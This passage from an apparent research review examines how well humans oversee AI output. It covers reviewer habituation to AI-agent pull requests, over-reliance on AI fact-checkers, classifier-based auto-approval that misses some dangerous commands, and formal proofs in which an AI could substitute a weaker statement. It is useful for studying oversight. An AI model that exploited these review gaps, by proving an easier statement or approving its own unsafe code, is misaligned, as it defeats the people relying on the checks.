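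Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. This fits the erosion view, and the decline came within a single session, as it did in most of the laboratory studies. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who approved quickly from the start.

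The test probably makes human review look worse than it is. The testers were not working on their own projects and had no files to lose. Anthropic was also testing its own product. It concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action, and still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. The test also does not show how an AI's approval affects people, because the testers who saw the requests had no classifier verdict to follow.

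### Programmers who start from an AI's review

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 participants, nearly all working developers, completed 72 reviews of short programs in which the researchers had planted faults. They wrote some reviews from scratch and started others from a review by GPT-4, a model that is now long outdated. For the rest, they started from a review that correctly listed every planted fault. The researchers had written this review themselves but presented it as automated.

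| Starting point | Planted faults reported (median) | Different lines commented on, all reviewers together | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 484 | 42 minutes |
| GPT-4's review | 50% | 371 | 56 minutes |
| Complete review | Usually 100% | 407 | 57 minutes |

Developers kept 89 percent of the problems listed in GPT-4's reviews, and mostly commented on the lines those reviews had flagged. The reviews contained an average of 42 percent of the planted faults. If developers had found half of the remaining faults, as they did when working alone, they would have reported about 71 percent in total, but they reported 50 percent. This looks like the omission errors in the flight simulator, since the developers in effect treated code without GPT-4 comments as approved.

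The 71 percent is only a rough benchmark, because the faults that GPT-4 missed may also have been the hardest for people to find. Tufano and colleagues also acknowledge that their experiment may have been too small to detect real effects. Developers who started from the complete review reported nearly all the faults, which shows that the harm depends on the AI's quality. A current model would come much closer to a complete review than GPT-4 did.

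The differences in time were not statistically significant, and later evidence on speed is mixed. Khare, Saini and colleagues (2025) found in *DeputyDev* that an AI reviewer shortened reviews in an experiment with more than 200 engineers at the company that built the tool. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many automated comments, but pull requests took longer to close.

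Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after the programmer has finished reviewing, but programmers may not welcome that. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar tried one tool that presented its review at the start and another that answered questions on demand. They generally preferred the review at the start, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

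Programmers do not trust code simply because it comes from an AI. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. They gave the labelled passages as much scrutiny as the others and spent more time on them. However, the label identified only the supposed author and did not suggest that anyone had approved the code.

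### Approval rates on real projects

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents on the code-sharing site GitHub, over about seven months of 2025. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. Comments per review fell by 22 percent between the earliest and latest tenths of the reviews. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell, so reviewers did not become more lenient in general.

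Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely. If the agents' code improved, however, a sensible reviewer would check less, and even one who checked just as closely would find fewer problems, leave fewer comments and approve more often. All four of the main agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. Planting the same faults in early and late pull requests would have given a much clearer answer.

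Reviewers report doing less thorough work. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Compared with before AI-assisted programming, 47 percent said they more often reviewed pull requests less thoroughly than they wanted to, while 19 percent said they did so less often. More of them felt pressure to review quickly, and one developer told the researchers that pull request authors "want an approval, they don't want a review".

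Yet 78 percent of the developers Newman and colleagues surveyed thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews. Both answers could be right if the AI finds more bugs than the hurried reviewer overlooks. Most developers also said their reviews had shifted towards questions of design and purpose, which is sensible if AI handles the details well. But those who used AI to review code had no less trouble keeping up with the volume. Only about 9 percent of the people invited responded, and the survey measured opinions instead of missed bugs.

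Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in their GitHub data received no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing on the rest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI research projects and found that people typically reviewed a smaller share of AI pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when every contributor counted equally, so it seems to come from a few people who submit a lot of AI-written code. A project can therefore lose much of its human review without any individual reviewer becoming less careful.

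### Google DeepMind's fact-checkers

Google DeepMind tested which kinds of AI assistance make people too trusting. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had online workers fact-check 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed.

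The AI was right on 87.7 percent of the sentences, compared with 75.1 percent for individual workers and 80.6 percent for a majority vote of the workers. Accuracy was highest, at 89.3 percent, when the AI's verdict was used wherever its confidence was above 62 percent and people decided the other 280 sentences. This division improved accuracy because people were right on 71.3 percent of those 280 sentences and the AI on only 60.5 percent.

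The researchers then gave new groups of workers different parts of the AI's output on these harder sentences.

| What workers saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71% | 62% |
| Search results and quotations | 79% | 64% |
| The same, with reasoning and a verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| The same, with the AI's confidence as well | 84% | Significantly worse than with no help |

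Workers who saw only search results and quotations did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. Using their majority votes for the harder sentences raised overall accuracy to 91.3 percent. Showing two AI arguments for opposite verdicts made no significant difference.

Jain and colleagues describe the losses in the last two rows as over-reliance. Some of that reliance may have been justified, since the AI was right more often than not. Gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The workers also sometimes deferred too little, since no group reached 100 percent on the sentences the AI got right. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) warns of a more extreme outcome, in which people always defer to a persuasive answer.

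A later round gives stronger evidence that the workers trusted the AI too much. By then they had practised, and their unaided accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. On the harder sentences, seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate overall than having no help. Seeing only the quotations no longer helped. Workers who knew how much they had improved should have given the verdict less weight.

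People in these experiments mainly judged sentences the AI was unsure about, and its confident verdicts would take effect without human review. The results are therefore a better guide to how people review cases an AI refers to them than to how they treat a confident approval.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

Machine-checked mathematics is the strongest case for deferring to a first pass. In a system such as Lean, a person or an AI writes a statement and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules, whoever wrote the proof. The kernel does not share an AI model's blind spots. An invalid proof could still pass if the kernel has a bug or the author added an unjustified assumption. Reviewers can guard against both by running a second checker and listing the assumptions the proof uses.

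The kernel does not check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose a lender wants proof that a program correctly sorts a list of loan amounts, but the formal statement requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, so there can be a valid proof for a useless program. The statement should also have required the output to contain the same amounts as the input.

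Definitions can mislead in a similar way. For the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean defines 2 minus 3 as 0, because subtraction has to give some answer and there are no negative numbers. A formula that looks familiar to mathematicians may therefore mean something slightly different than they expect.

The kernel's pass ratio is very large for errors in the deduction, because it passes valid proofs and almost no invalid ones, so a reviewer has little reason to check the steps again. For errors in the statement, the ratio is about 1, because the kernel passes a valid proof of the wrong statement as readily as a valid proof of the right one. The reviewer should therefore read the statement as carefully as if no software had checked the work. Reading only the statement may reduce the job from a hundred pages of argument to a page or two, although the definitions on those pages can depend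 on many others. It also helps if a person settles the formal statement before an AI starts on the proof, so that the AI cannot substitute a weaker statement that is easier to prove.

Most AI-written work has no checker like this. Software tests come closest, but they usually cover only the examples that someone thought to include.

### How far the comparison with mortgages goes

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Codex writes and reviews code with the same underlying model, whereas mortgage software assessed loan applications it had not written. In tests on known faults, the reviewer found a smaller share of those in Codex's code than in human-written code. In use, 46 percent of its comments on Codex's code led to a change, compared with 53 percent for human-written code. OpenAI considers the reviewer similarly effective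 on both. Two checks that share a weakness protect less than their separate records suggest, as with the loans whose false income figures fooled both the software and the underwriter. The problem could be worse for AI, because a model that does not recognise an unsafe piece of code may both write it and approve it.

The extra work also has a different cause. Lenders turned to automation when refinancing surged, whereas AI itself creates much of the extra work people now have to review. Anthropic's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although the company warns that this overstates the gain in productivity. Countrywide is only an analogy, but if software companies respond to the pressure for speed as it did, managers will drop human review before reviewers have had much chance to lower their standards. One developer interviewed by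 Newman and colleagues mentioned needing "to merge 3 PRs a week", a target that, much like Countrywide's bonuses, rewards finishing work.

Feedback is often much faster for code than for loans, since a bad change can crash a program within minutes. Companies can also test a new checker on old mistakes. When Anthropic did this, it found its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Lenders' experience is more relevant to faults that stay hidden, such as a security hole that nobody has exploited yet or a design that makes later changes difficult. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports a related worry among programmers, so far based on opinion rather than measurement, that shallow reviews now will leave people less able to review the same code later.

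A mortgage "accept" could relieve the lender of some of the risk. Anthropic and OpenAI offer no such relief when they announce their automatic approvals, and both warn that the checks can fail. A programmer whose own files are at stake therefore has more reason to stay careful than an underwriter whose employer was about to sell the loan. The mortgage comparison fits better in large companies, where the person who approves a change may not have to repair it. It fits better still when the loss falls on customers whose data leaks, since they had no part in the approval.

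AI checkers also change faster than mortgage software did. An "accept" from Freddie Mac's software became much weaker evidence between the 1995 and 2000 versions, and underwriters had five years to notice. Anthropic and OpenAI can revise their checkers within weeks. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review about a week before Anthropic published a comparison with the old one. Frequent updates let a company fix a known weakness in far less time than a mortgage lender needed to collect enough defaults to find one. But the underwriters' experience suggests that reviewers who have learned how far to trust one version may soon trust the next too much or too little. A published miss rate, such as Anthropic's 17 percent, may describe a version no longer in use.
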